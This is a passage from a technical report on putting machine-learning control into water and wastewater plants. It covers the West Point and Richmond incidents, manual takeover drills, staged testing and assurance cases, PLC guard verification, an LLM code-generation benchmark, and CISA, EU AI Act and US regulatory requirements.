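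The operators had about 10 minutes between the gates closing and the first overflow. Although they could already control the raw sewage pumps by hand, they did not stop those pumps until 38 minutes after the overflow began. During that time, they repeatedly tried to restart two effluent pumps whose discharge valves they could not open. They were also trying to protect colleagues around the site and to delay discharging untreated sewage for as long as possible.

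The alarms made it harder to recognise what mattered. AECOM counted 2,315 in 51 minutes, while Kelly counted 2,155 in a slightly longer period. Even the lower count averages more than 340 in 10 minutes, over thirty times the ISA-18.2 alarm-flood threshold for one operator. The system had not prioritised the alarms and had no automatic indication that the plant was flooding.

The decision to stop the pumps was also difficult because it meant sending sewage into Puget Sound. Waiting did not prevent that, and the plant eventually discharged more than 180 million gallons (680,000 m³) of stormwater mixed with some sewage, according to Kelly's preliminary figure. The flood also caused $23 million of damage (King County, 2019). In early May, the utility still expected to need several more days to comply fully with its environmental permits.

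Accounts differ on how much blame the operators deserve. A Seattle Times analysis gave human error a major role, while the utility replied that staff had acted appropriately (Water Online, 2017). AECOM concluded that the operators did everything that could reasonably be expected, and that their training had not prepared them for this kind of emergency. AECOM's conclusion seems fairer, since a clear rule on when to bypass treatment could have spared them that decision. AECOM recommended such guidelines, along with more passive relief that works without power or automation.

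The site also left little room for delay. KNKX (2017), a local radio station, quotes an AECOM consultant who said that West Point occupies less land than the region's Brightwater plant but has to treat ten times the flow. AECOM found that the plant could handle its peak flow only if every system was working.

### Richmond, January 2025

Richmond's water plant could draw power from two feeders, each from a different substation. For more than 20 years it had used a cost-saving "Winter Mode", in which one feeder supplied both of its treatment lines. If that feeder failed, an automatic switch was supposed to bring in the other. At 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, a winter storm cut the feeder in use. The switch had a burned-out coil and did not operate, so the plant lost all power for 80 minutes. Its backup generators needed an electrician to start and connect them, and none was on site.

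Gravity kept water flowing through the filters into the clearwell, an underground tank for filtered water, while the pumps that emptied it were off. The flow was about 42,000 gallons a minute (2.7 m³ per second). SEH estimates that the clearwell would overflow in under 3 minutes in these conditions, so by the time-to-act formula it had less than about 480 m³ free. The water spilled into basement rooms that held pump motors and valve controls.

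To protect against this, the control logic was supposed to close all 22 filter outlet valves on backup battery power during a power failure. The valves needed more than a minute to close, but SCADA's filter records turned bad in less than a minute, so SEH concludes that the batteries were worn out. The batteries weren't on a maintenance schedule, and staff relied on the units' built-in health monitors. Work orders from 2021 and 2022 recorded earlier failures of the same backup system, including one that coincided with a flood.

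West Point's operators had far too many alarms, while Richmond's had too few. Richmond's switchgear alarms no longer reached the control room because an earlier project had abandoned the connection. When the controllers lost power, SCADA could no longer show that the valves were still open. To check the valves or close them by hand, operators had to go to the lowest level of the filter gallery, which floods first.

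The three operators on shift noticed the flooding within 5 minutes and started two portable pumps, as the plant's flood checklist required. But together the pumps could remove only about 3,500 gallons a minute, about 8% of the inflow. Even if they had run from the start, they would have delayed the overflow by less than 20 seconds. The only step that could have made much difference was stopping the flow through the filters, and the checklist did not include it.

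According to The Richmonder's *Richmond water plant didn’t have copy of emergency manual*, the city's consultants, HNTB, found that staff did not begin closing valves until 7:40 a.m., after power had returned. SEH describes 19 inlet gates that operators had to wind shut by hand, which took at least half an hour for most of them. The missing manual probably made little difference to the flood, because staff followed its instructions anyway and the instructions were wrong for the situation.

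The investigations differ on staffing. The City of Richmond (2025), summarising HNTB's findings, lists inadequate staffing and training among the underlying factors. SEH calculated that an electrician on site would have restored power at 6:35 a.m. instead of 7:05, allowing 15 minutes to reach the equipment and 35 to diagnose and fix the fault. That would still have been too late to keep the equipment dry. The calculation is convincing for the flood itself, which began within minutes, but better training could still have shortened the recovery.

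During the recovery, staff also lacked information they needed. SCADA remained unavailable for 18 hours because its network could not reconnect to the controllers until a contractor intervened. A remote pump station that wasn't connected to SCADA kept running unattended and emptied the plant's chlorine contact tanks. The next day, operators began cleaning the filters without knowing that someone had switched off the waste pumps, and the basement flooded again.

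Customers began losing water on the evening of 6 January. The plant returned to normal production on 9 January, and the city lifted its advice to boil water on 11 January. SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) attributes the crisis to the failure to test the backup batteries and the valve closure. It also describes staff who had worked around known faults for so long that they accepted them as normal. Axios' *Richmond's water crisis was preventable, a new report finds* (2025) reports that Virginia's health commissioner called the crisis "completely avoidable".

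Richmond is a poor example of skill loss through automation. Many of its staff had decades of experience, and they set pump speeds and chemical doses by hand every day, partly because they couldn't trust the flow meters. Their manual skill could not compensate for valves nobody could reach and a tank that filled in 3 minutes. SEH recommends more automation.

### Making takeover workable

A manual drill should reproduce the conditions of a real failure. In the running example, a supervisor could disconnect the edge computer during steady load and have the operator control ammonium by hand for two hours, with the PLC's limits still active. A harder version would also hide the SCADA screens, so the operator has to use the local panel and a portable probe. Some drills should begin with a plausible but wrong recommendation, because the process-control experiment suggests that seeing an aid fail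 makes people check it more.

Drills have to reach every crew. If a plant has five crews and holds one drill a month, each crew practises only every five months, and someone who misses a session may go almost a year without practice. Richmond's emergency manual already recommended a tabletop exercise every year, an operational one every three years and a full-scale one every five. But some staff didn't know the manual existed, and SEH had to recommend that the utility carry out the exercises.

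A drill should also measure how long the crew takes to respond, so that this can be compared with the time available to act. If a crew needs 12 minutes to start a standby pump and the wet well overflows in 5, more practice is unlikely to make the crew fast enough. The station needs a larger well or an automatic pump start that doesn't depend on the model.

Staff have to be able to reach local controls during an emergency. After the Richmond outage, HNTB recommended valve position indicators and open/close switches where operators could safely use them during minor flooding. It also recommended floats in the clearwell that would override other commands and close the filter valves. The City of Richmond's *2025 Water Crisis* (2025), which tracks the recommendations, listed both as in progress in April 2025. For an aeration tank, the equivalent is a panel beside the blowers that works when both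 the edge computer and SCADA are down, with a selector switch that physically disconnects the model's commands.

Staffing plans should start from the same calculation. HNTB recommended that on-call maintenance staff be able to reach the plant within 30 minutes during storms if the city couldn't keep them on site. This would help with repairs, but 30 minutes is ten times as long as the clearwell took to overflow. The city has also reviewed its staffing with the aim of adding a fourth operator to each shift. A utility that introduces a model to save labour should check that the remaining night crew can still run the plant by hand, including any work that needs two people in different places. At Richmond, for example, priming a filtered-water pump takes one operator at SCADA and another in the pump room.

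Written procedures need testing against the plant's actual flows and equipment. Checking Richmond's flood checklist against the pump capacities would have revealed its error in a few minutes. A useful procedure for model failure would state which reading triggers a takeover, who may order it, which switch to use and what to check afterwards. It should also settle in advance any choice between two harms, such as flooding a plant or bypassing treatment.

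Backup equipment needs to be tested under realistic load. SEH cites manufacturers' advice to test critical backup batteries every six months. A proper test at Richmond would have cut the normal power supply and timed how long all 22 valves took to close. Testing lowers the risk of failure but doesn't eliminate it. An outside company tested Richmond's switchgear every three years, most recently in 2022, and the automatic switch still failed before the next test was due.

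## Testing and evidence before a model is given control

A test only shows how equipment behaved during that test, so before a utility lets a model control its blowers, someone has to argue that the results will also hold in conditions the utility can't reproduce, such as a storm during a sensor fault. Safety engineers write this reasoning down as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. The assurance case and pass marks below are worked examples for the aeration tank.

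### An assurance case for the aeration tank

A useful claim is narrow enough to test. For the aeration tank, the claim could be that, at ordinary load and with healthy bacteria, a wrong model output will not keep the true effluent ammonium above 3 mg/L for more than four hours. The argument is that this claim is true if the following five premises are true.

| Part | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
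| Model | It rarely writes a badly wrong setpoint | Replay, simulation and shadow-mode results |
| Sensors | The ammonium analyser reads no more than 0.3 mg/L too low | Cleaning records and laboratory samples |
| Command limits | The PLC accepts only recent setpoints between 0.8 and 2.5 mg/L | Bench tests and a proof of the PLC logic |
| Fallback | The PLC takes over after two readings above 3 mg/L, and conventional control then lowers the ammonium | Injected faults and the conventional controller's past performance |
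| Operators | They notice problems that trigger no alarm and can run the tank by hand | Timed drills |

If the model's setpoint sticks at 0.8 mg/L and the analyser is accurate, the rough process model used earlier predicts that ammonium stays above 3 mg/L for less than an hour before conventional control brings it back down. If the analyser instead reads 0.3 mg/L too low, that time rises to about three hours, and the claim still holds.

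If the analyser reads 1 mg/L too low, the claim fails. The true value is above 3 mg/L for about six hours before the PLC reacts. The fallback controller then holds the reading at 2 mg/L, so the true value is 3 mg/L.

The weakest premise is therefore that the analyser reads correctly. The model uses its reading as an input, the PLC uses it to trigger fallback, the conventional controller uses it as feedback, and the operators see it on their screens. An error in that reading can undermine every row of the table except the command limits. The utility can add a second analyser that works on a different principle, or make a weaker claim that daily laboratory samples can support, such as a limit of two days.

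### Seven stages and their exit criteria

CISA advises owners to test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. It asks for "sufficient testing" before the production stage but sets no pass criterion. The table below divides testing into more stages and gives an exit criterion for each.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Exit criterion |
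|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Forecast errors and crashes on missing data | How the tank would have responded to the model's setpoints | Over a year of records kept out of training, forecasts beat "no change" in every season and in storms |
| Process simulation | Effects of different setpoints, loads and discharges | Anything the simulator gets wrong | In 1,000 simulated weeks with varied process constants, ammonium never exceeds its level under conventional control by more than 0.5 mg/L |
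| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | Timing faults, unit errors and failed handovers | Fouling, worn equipment and the behaviour of real bacteria | Every injected fault leads to the expected state |
| Shadow mode | Problems with live data, and disagreements with the current controller | Effects of the model's setpoints | After 90 days that include a storm, engineers can explain every disagreement above 0.5 mg/L |
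| Advisory use | Whether operators catch bad advice, and how the tank responds to advice they accept | Effects of the advice they refuse | Operators reject at least 18 of 20 planted errors |
| Limited setpoint writing | The tank's response to the model's own commands | Behaviour outside the permitted range | Ammonium is no higher than under conventional control, and no fallback remains unexplained |
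| Wider authority | Performance at night, in every season and across the full range | Rare events that have not yet happened | None. The utility reviews the results every year and returns to an earlier stage after a major update |

### Why replay can't test a controller

In replay, engineers feed past plant records to the model and compare its outputs with what happened next. This is a good test of a forecast because the records contain the values the model was trying to predict. The records are real plant data, so CISA's advice to avoid exposing production data in test systems applies.

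Setpoints are different because they change what happens next. Suppose the records show an oxygen setpoint of 2.0 mg/L from 08:00 to 12:00, with ammonium steady at 2.0 mg/L, and the model would have chosen a setpoint of 1.2 mg/L. The rough process model predicts that ammonium would have climbed to about 2.6 mg/L by noon at the lower setpoint, but the records can't confirm this because they only show what happened at the higher one.

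The mismatch also grows with each step because, from the second decision onwards, replay gives the model readings from a tank it isn't controlling. If the model had been in control, its next ammonium reading would have been slightly higher, and it might have raised the setpoint.

Data from past hours at 1.2 mg/L are a poor substitute, because the old controller probably used that setpoint mostly at night, when the load was low.

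A process simulator responds to the model's own setpoints, but its predictions may be wrong. For example, Simethy and colleagues' learned simulator classed unsafe low-oxygen plans as safe. Engineers should therefore vary the simulated process widely and use at least one simulator that was not used to train the model.

### Injected faults and takeover drills

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real PLC and edge computer to a simulated tank, so engineers can cause faults that would be unacceptable at a working plant. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling, but they can't show what happens when the real PLC loses power.

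| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased analyser | Subtract 1 mg/L from the simulated signal | The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm within three hours |
| Frozen analyser | Send the same value as a series of new samples | The edge computer flags the reading after six samples |
| Lost analyser link | Unplug the analyser | The last command expires 15 minutes after its sample, and the PLC enters fallback |
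| Crashed model | Stop the model but leave the heartbeat program running | The heartbeat stops after the next missed inference, and fallback begins within about 13 minutes of the crash |
| Intermittent network | Drop two of every three heartbeats | The PLC enters fallback after ten misses, in about 15 minutes |
| Power failure | Cut power to the edge computer, then to the whole cabinet | The PLC keeps running on its battery and does not return control to the model without an operator's approval |
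| Operator takeover | Disconnect the model without warning and hide the SCADA screens | The crew controls the tank from the local panel before the available time runs out |

The team should trigger each fault several times, at different moments, because the delay before fallback depends on when the last heartbeat or sample arrived. They should also combine faults, for example by cutting the network while the analyser reads low, because a storm can cause several at once.

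Part of the last test should be done at the real plant. Bench testing can confirm that the selector switch works, but a drill is needed to check whether the night crew can find it and control the tank.

### Shadow mode, advice and limited control

In shadow mode, the model receives live data while another controller chooses the setpoints, so, like replay, it can't show how the plant would respond to the model's own setpoints. Its advantage over replay is that the model has to cope with late samples, unflagged cleaning and wrongly set clocks, problems that developers may have removed from the historical records.

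In advisory mode, the model's recommendations affect the tank for the first time, but only when operators accept them. If operators accept 90% of the recommendations and refuse the 10% that look riskiest, good results reflect their judgement as well as the quality of the recommendations, and don't show how the model would perform without them.

In a limited trial, the model could write setpoints on day shifts only, with the PLC keeping them within 0.5 mg/L of the conventional controller's setpoint. The utility can then compare the two controllers fairly by choosing at random which one runs each day. It should exclude data from the first few hours after each switch, when conditions in the tank still reflect the previous controller.

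Such a trial takes months. Suppose daily energy use varies by about 10% after correction for load, and the model really saves 5%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 63 days under each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Most savings that vendors report come from shorter or less controlled comparisons.

### How little a clean record proves

Dangerous failures should be far rarer than energy savings are small, and a trial is a poor way to measure rare events. Suppose they occur at random with a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

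e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

A 90-day trial lasts 2,160 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is one every 720 hours, so the trial is still compatible with a dangerous failure every 30 days.

To show that dangerous failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours, the plant would have to run for about 300,000 hours (34 years) without one. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours (54 years). Operating conditions and the model would also have to stay the same throughout, so a utility that updates its model every year could never build up such a record.

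Aeration models usually learn from their own plant's data, so ten plants would probably run ten different models. If they all ran the same model, they could together collect 300,000 hours in about three and a half years.

A simulator as fast as the Avedøre one, running at one-minute steps, would cover 300,000 hours in about six hours of computing. The result would give an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulation, so simulated hours cannot replace hours of real operation.

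Real equipment can also be hard to test repeatedly. Wang and colleagues considered a method that estimates the probability of a safety violation by running a system many times, but rejected it for the Singapore water-treatment testbed, partly because frequent restarts weren't practical.

### Integrity levels and simpler layers

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). These are the ranges for functions that operate continuously or respond to frequent demands:

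| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean record needed to show a rate below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 34,000 years |

Even 34 years of operation without a failure would only reach the threshold for the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. The standard also has requirements for design and development that an operating record can't satisfy.

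Designers avoid this problem by basing the safety claim on a simpler layer. A float switch or relay has few ways to fail, and its maker may have failure data from thousands of identical units. Engineers can also test it by creating the condition it should respond to.

If the model runs for 3,000 hours (125 days) without a dangerous output, that supports a dangerous-output rate below 1 in 1,000 hours. If the guard that should block such outputs also passes 300 independent bench tests, its chance of failing when needed is below about 1%. If the two fail independently, dangerous failures of the whole arrangement occur less than once in 100,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same rate through operation alone would take 34 years.

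That calculation depends heavily on the model and the guard failing independently. If a low ammonium reading both causes the bad setpoint and stops the guard from reacting, the 1% no longer applies. Bench tests also leave out ageing. The floats at West Point stuck even though they were simple and independently wired.

Most aeration errors risk breaching a discharge permit rather than endangering people, so the utility may not need an integrity level for this tank. It is more likely to need one for shutting off a chlorine gas supply after a leak. If so, it should assign the level to the gas detector, controller and valve that perform the shutoff, and keep the model out of it.

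### What the standards and AMLAS ask for

IEC 61508 was not designed for trained models. BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

The main published document on this gap is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The aeration tank is an example of the second, because the PLC protects the process from the model. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for suppliers to meet.

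Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, says it should be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was still a committee draft in April 2026, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Voting closed on 11 April, according to the project record. A utility should check the status of each part before writing it into a contract.

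AMLAS, a method from the University of York, addresses the model's part of the assurance case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the process has six stages, covering the model's role, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment.

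For the aeration model, a safety requirement could be that its ammonium forecast is never more than 1 mg/L too low while the load is rising. The team would then have to show that the training data contain enough periods of rising load and that the model meets the requirement on data its developers had not used. For deployment, they would need evidence that the model still meets the requirement with the plant's own sensors and delays, or that the system detects when it doesn't.

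The 2021 guidance document is version 1. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) have since published a peer-reviewed account of the guidance, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. The paper uses an object detector for a self-driving car as its main example and reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. A water utility would have to work out its own requirements for slow processes and fouled sensors.

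A set of objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes tolerating operating inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs. Engineers could test this by giving a model trained on summer data a week of winter temperatures and checking that the system abstains or falls back.

These methods reveal gaps in the evidence, such as having no data from a winter storm, before the model takes control, but none of them makes a wrong model safe.

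### Proving the PLC's guard logic

The PLC's limits and fallback are fixed logic, so engineers can sometimes prove properties of them. A simplified guard for the aeration tank might be:

model_active = heartbeat_ok AND command_valid AND NOT ammonium_high

The property to prove is that model_active and ammonium_high are never both true at the end of a scan. With three inputs, an engineer can check all eight combinations by hand. A real program also has timers and counters, and one 16-bit counter has 65,536 possible values. According to Dantas and colleagues, a modern solver can check all of them in a single query.

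The October 2026 version of ESBMC-PLC checks programs written in ladder diagram, a PLC language that looks like a relay circuit. Using a method called k-induction, it first checks that no sequence of inputs can violate a given property in the first few scans. It then checks that if the property holds for several scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. If both checks succeed, the property holds however long the PLC runs.

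Dantas and colleagues tested the tool on 241 program variants with known answers. It proved 127 safe, found the violation in 90 and rejected 17 that used features it doesn't support. It also reported the other seven as safe, but those results depended on arithmetic that could overflow, so the team did not count them as correct. The median run took about 0.03 seconds.

The tool gave no wrong verdicts when checked against the current labels, although the team had corrected one label after an earlier run contradicted it. PLCverif, a separate tool, gave the same verdicts on all 207 variants in the comparison. This agreement is probably stronger evidence than the results against the labels, since most of the labels came from the developers.

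Tools such as PLCverif find mistakes that people miss. In a controller for a stairwell light, pressing a button triggered a "set" command and then a "reset" command in the same scan, so the button never turned the light on. This was not obvious from the diagram. PLCverif has also found faults that manual review had missed in a safety interlock at the physics laboratory CERN.

All 127 proofs concern properties that a single scan preserves, which leaves important gaps. If a PLC had two counters of missed heartbeats, for example, the tool would probably fail to prove that they always reach three together, because that depends on many earlier scans. PLCverif proved such a property with a different method.

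The tool also lacks support for comparison blocks that control a rung (one line of the ladder diagram), which three of the refused programs used. A check that the setpoint is between 0.8 and 2.5 mg/L could easily need such a block. The team's earlier version accepts Structured Text, a text-based PLC language, by translating it into C. But when the team verified C translations of the ladder programs, it could at first prove the safety of only two of the 128 that direct verification had judged safe. To prove more, it had to add facts about the compiler's internal variables by hand.

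There is also little evidence from real programs. The team wrote 217 of the 241 variants. The tool accepted 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects, and most of the 413 were teaching or hobby work. The tool's performance on a treatment plant's full PLC program is unknown.

Even a valid proof covers only the stated property. If a wiring or programming error means ammonium_high can never become true, the guard property always holds but protects nothing. The tool checks for such empty proofs and found two among 207 properties, but it can detect only those caused by the program itself. If the analyser reads 1 mg/L too low, the flag stays off when the true value passes 3 mg/L, even though the proof is correct. Engineers need the sensor checks and the injected faults to cover that case.

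### PLC programs from language models

Engineers can now also ask a language model to write the guard program itself, which is the third use of AI in TR 5469. A program that compiles is valid in the PLC's language but may still do the wrong thing. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

One test used 301 programming tasks in Structured Text, each with a written requirement and a hidden reference program. Software ran each generated program and its reference on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. A program failed if any output differed. The test covered 684 input scenarios and 61,424 scans.

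Eight language models attempted every task with four generation methods, for a total of 9,632 attempts. Of these, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed when run. With a single direct request, GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.68% compiling and 84.39% passing, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did worst, with 69.10% compiling and 58.47% passing.

With direct requests, the average pass rate fell from 87.17% when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 48.61% when it had more than 80. Each stage of the Singapore testbed has on the order of hundreds of lines of PLC code, so pass rates for short tasks are a poor guide to results for a whole treatment stage.

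One failure shows why the comparison has to cover every scan. GPT-4o's program was supposed to shift four stored bits along by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. Starting from 1111, shifting in a zero should give 0111, but the program gave 0000. A reset two scans later made the outputs correct again, so a check of only the final state would have passed the program.

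Chen and colleagues studied 157 such failures from five of the models. Checking only the final scan missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A bench test that monitors a PLC through SCADA would do worse, because polling every 5 seconds captures only one in 50 scans of a PLC with a 0.1-second cycle. The test equipment should therefore record outputs inside the PLC on every scan. Even a brief error can have lasting effects, for example if a false reset permanently clears a blower's safety trip.

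The team also had the language model write tests for its own programs. The complete method generated five programs, repaired those that didn't compile and used the tests to choose one. It raised the pass rate from 74.63% to 83.31%, but most of that gain came from generating several programs and repairing them. In a smaller check, the correct reference program passed only 75 of 138 usable test sets. A model that misunderstands the requirement can put the same mistake into both the program and its tests.

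Passing this benchmark is also limited evidence, because the typical task ran for only 15 scans and no program controlled physical equipment. The eight models tested did not include the strongest available in autumn 2026, which may have higher pass rates. But for every model and method, fewer programs passed than compiled, even in combinations where over 99% compiled.

A process engineer should write the required properties and expected outputs for a generated guard program without referring to the generated code. The utility can then run the program scan by scan on the bench PLC, prove the simpler properties and repeat the fault injections. If the language model later changes even one line of the program, those tests have to start again.

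## Rules, guidance and responsibility

After testing a model, a utility still has to satisfy its regulators, and someone has to be responsible for a wrong command. The most detailed guidance on AI in plant control is voluntary, and the EU's binding duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027. US law mostly regulates the plant, its operators and its water, regardless of which software controls the plant.

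### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The second principle includes asking whether an established technology would be enough. For the aeration tank, that could mean retuning the conventional control loop before buying an AI model.

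The guidance favors keeping a person in the loop, in a way that depends on what the AI does. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the utility's existing process for approving changes. Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA wants safety thresholds, alternative sensors or state changes that give a person a chance to intervene. Requiring the operator's approval before the aeration model leaves fallback provides such a chance.

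CISA's guidance gives its firmest warning about large language models, which can invent plausible but false information. CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An engineer could still use one to draft PLC code and then test the code. But an agent that decides when drainage pumps must start to prevent a flood would be making a safety decision.

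CISA also expects owners to add the AI system's failure states, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their safety and incident response plans.

The guidance gives no error rate, delay or response time for the fallback thresholds that owners are supposed to set. Its only performance figures come from a fictional generator project, which aims to predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The project sets no figure for false alarms, which only have to be "rare".

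CISA could have asked each owner to write down a threshold for fallback, the time allowed for it and the test that proves it works. As its guidance stands, one utility could fall back at 3 mg/L of ammonium and another at 10 mg/L, and both could claim to follow it. A single number for all plants would make little sense, because a safe ammonium limit at one plant may be useless at another.

The document states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but a utility can make parts of it binding on suppliers by copying them into a contract.

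### When a water model is high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It allows high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI "intended to be used as safety components" in several kinds of infrastructure, among them "the supply of water" (European Union, 2024). Whether most water-control models count as high-risk therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component".

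The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Act excludes AI that serves solely non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

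The European Union's *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A fire alarm fits this description better than a controller the plant relies on every minute. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article.

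In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that the organisation using the AI must be a "critical entity", which a government designates under a separate EU directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a large city's utility but not at a small utility.

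A leak alert that helps a utility plan repairs is probably not high-risk. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because separate safety systems keep working without it, and a power-grid warning that is one precaution among several. But they include an AI sensor that monitors water pressure. If a utility removed its conventional low-pressure alarms and relied on the leak model to detect a dangerous loss of pressure, the model would probably become a safety component.

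The aeration optimiser fits the exclusion for performance optimisation fairly well. Its most likely serious failure would send ammonium into a river and harm fish, whereas the definition covers harm to people and property. The exclusion would apply less clearly if a drinking-water works drew from the river just downstream.

A chlorine-dosing controller for drinking water is probably high-risk at a designated utility, even if the vendor sells the model as a way to save chemicals. Disinfection protects health, and a wrong dose can make people ill. The vendor could reply that the plant can't run without dosing control, so the controller isn't a safety component in the recital's sense, or that an independent chlorine analyser and interlock would stop a dangerous dose. The second argument is better because separate safety systems count in the Commission's examples. But the interlock would have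 to catch every dangerous dose, including one that stays slightly too low for hours.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so asking an operator to approve each dose wouldn't change it by itself. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system does a narrow or preparatory task, for which the Act allows an exemption. Splitting the controller into a forecasting model and a dosing model wouldn't change the classification either, because the draft assesses linked systems as a whole.

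### Does "supply of water" include wastewater?

Read plainly, the AI Act's reference to the supply of water doesn't cover wastewater. The European Union's *Resilience of Critical Entities Directive* (2022) names drinking water and waste water as separate sectors, and Industrial Cyber's *EU Commission publishes list identifying critical entities for key sectors* reports that the Commission's list of essential services does the same. Lawmakers could have named both in the AI Act if they had wanted to cover both.

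The European Commission includes one sewage example, a model that predicts overflows affecting drinking water. It gives the distribution of drinking water as the reason, which implies that the entry does not cover overflow forecasts without that effect. On that reading, the entry does not cover the running example either, whether or not aeration is a safety function. It would probably cover a plant that turns treated wastewater into drinking water.

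This distinction is strange, because sewage in streets and homes also endangers health. But a court would have to read "supply" very broadly to cover an ordinary sewage works.

All these answers are provisional. The general principles section of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

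### EU duties and dates

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply, but only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The new date applies even if the other standards aren't ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

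A high-risk system already in service on that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Moving a chlorine model from advising operators to writing setpoints would probably count as such a change, though routine retraining may not. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include a city's own water department, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

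Most of the duties for high-risk systems are in the 2024 text of the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, in this case the utility, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The utility must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. For a chlorine controller, suspending use means switching to fallback control. A utility with no working fallback could comply only by cutting off the water or supplying it undisinfected.

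The European Union already requires vendors and utilities to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems. This duty applies whatever the risk class, so it covers the aeration optimiser too, but it doesn't require them to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

### US rules for plants, operators and water

US rules for plants that run without staff come closest to regulating AI control. The Ten States Standards, published by the Great Lakes - Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), which represents ten states and Ontario, are design standards that include a policy statement on automated or unattended surface-water plants. The policy calls for an engineering report explaining how the utility will monitor critical equipment, respond to alarms and staff the plant. The standards bind a utility only where its state applies them.

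Wisconsin, one of the ten, has detailed requirements for unattended water plants in its own regulations. The State of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Administrative Code* calls for alarms for flooding, power failure, chemical feeder failure and a chemical feed outside its desired range, among other conditions. The plant also needs:

- manual override of every treatment function
- battery backup for the control systems
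- standby operators and a daily visit by an operator
- a manual that covers alarm responses and challenge testing of the communication and control systems

These requirements make sense whether a PLC program or a trained model chooses the dose. But a feed alarm won't detect a wrong dose inside the desired range, and a daily visit won't protect against a tank that overflows in minutes.

Licensing rules govern who may make treatment decisions. EPA's 1999 guidelines for state certification programmes require certificates for staff who make process decisions affecting public health through water quality or quantity. AWWA (2025), the main US association of water professionals, supports mandatory certification for people in responsible charge. States license wastewater operators under their own laws.

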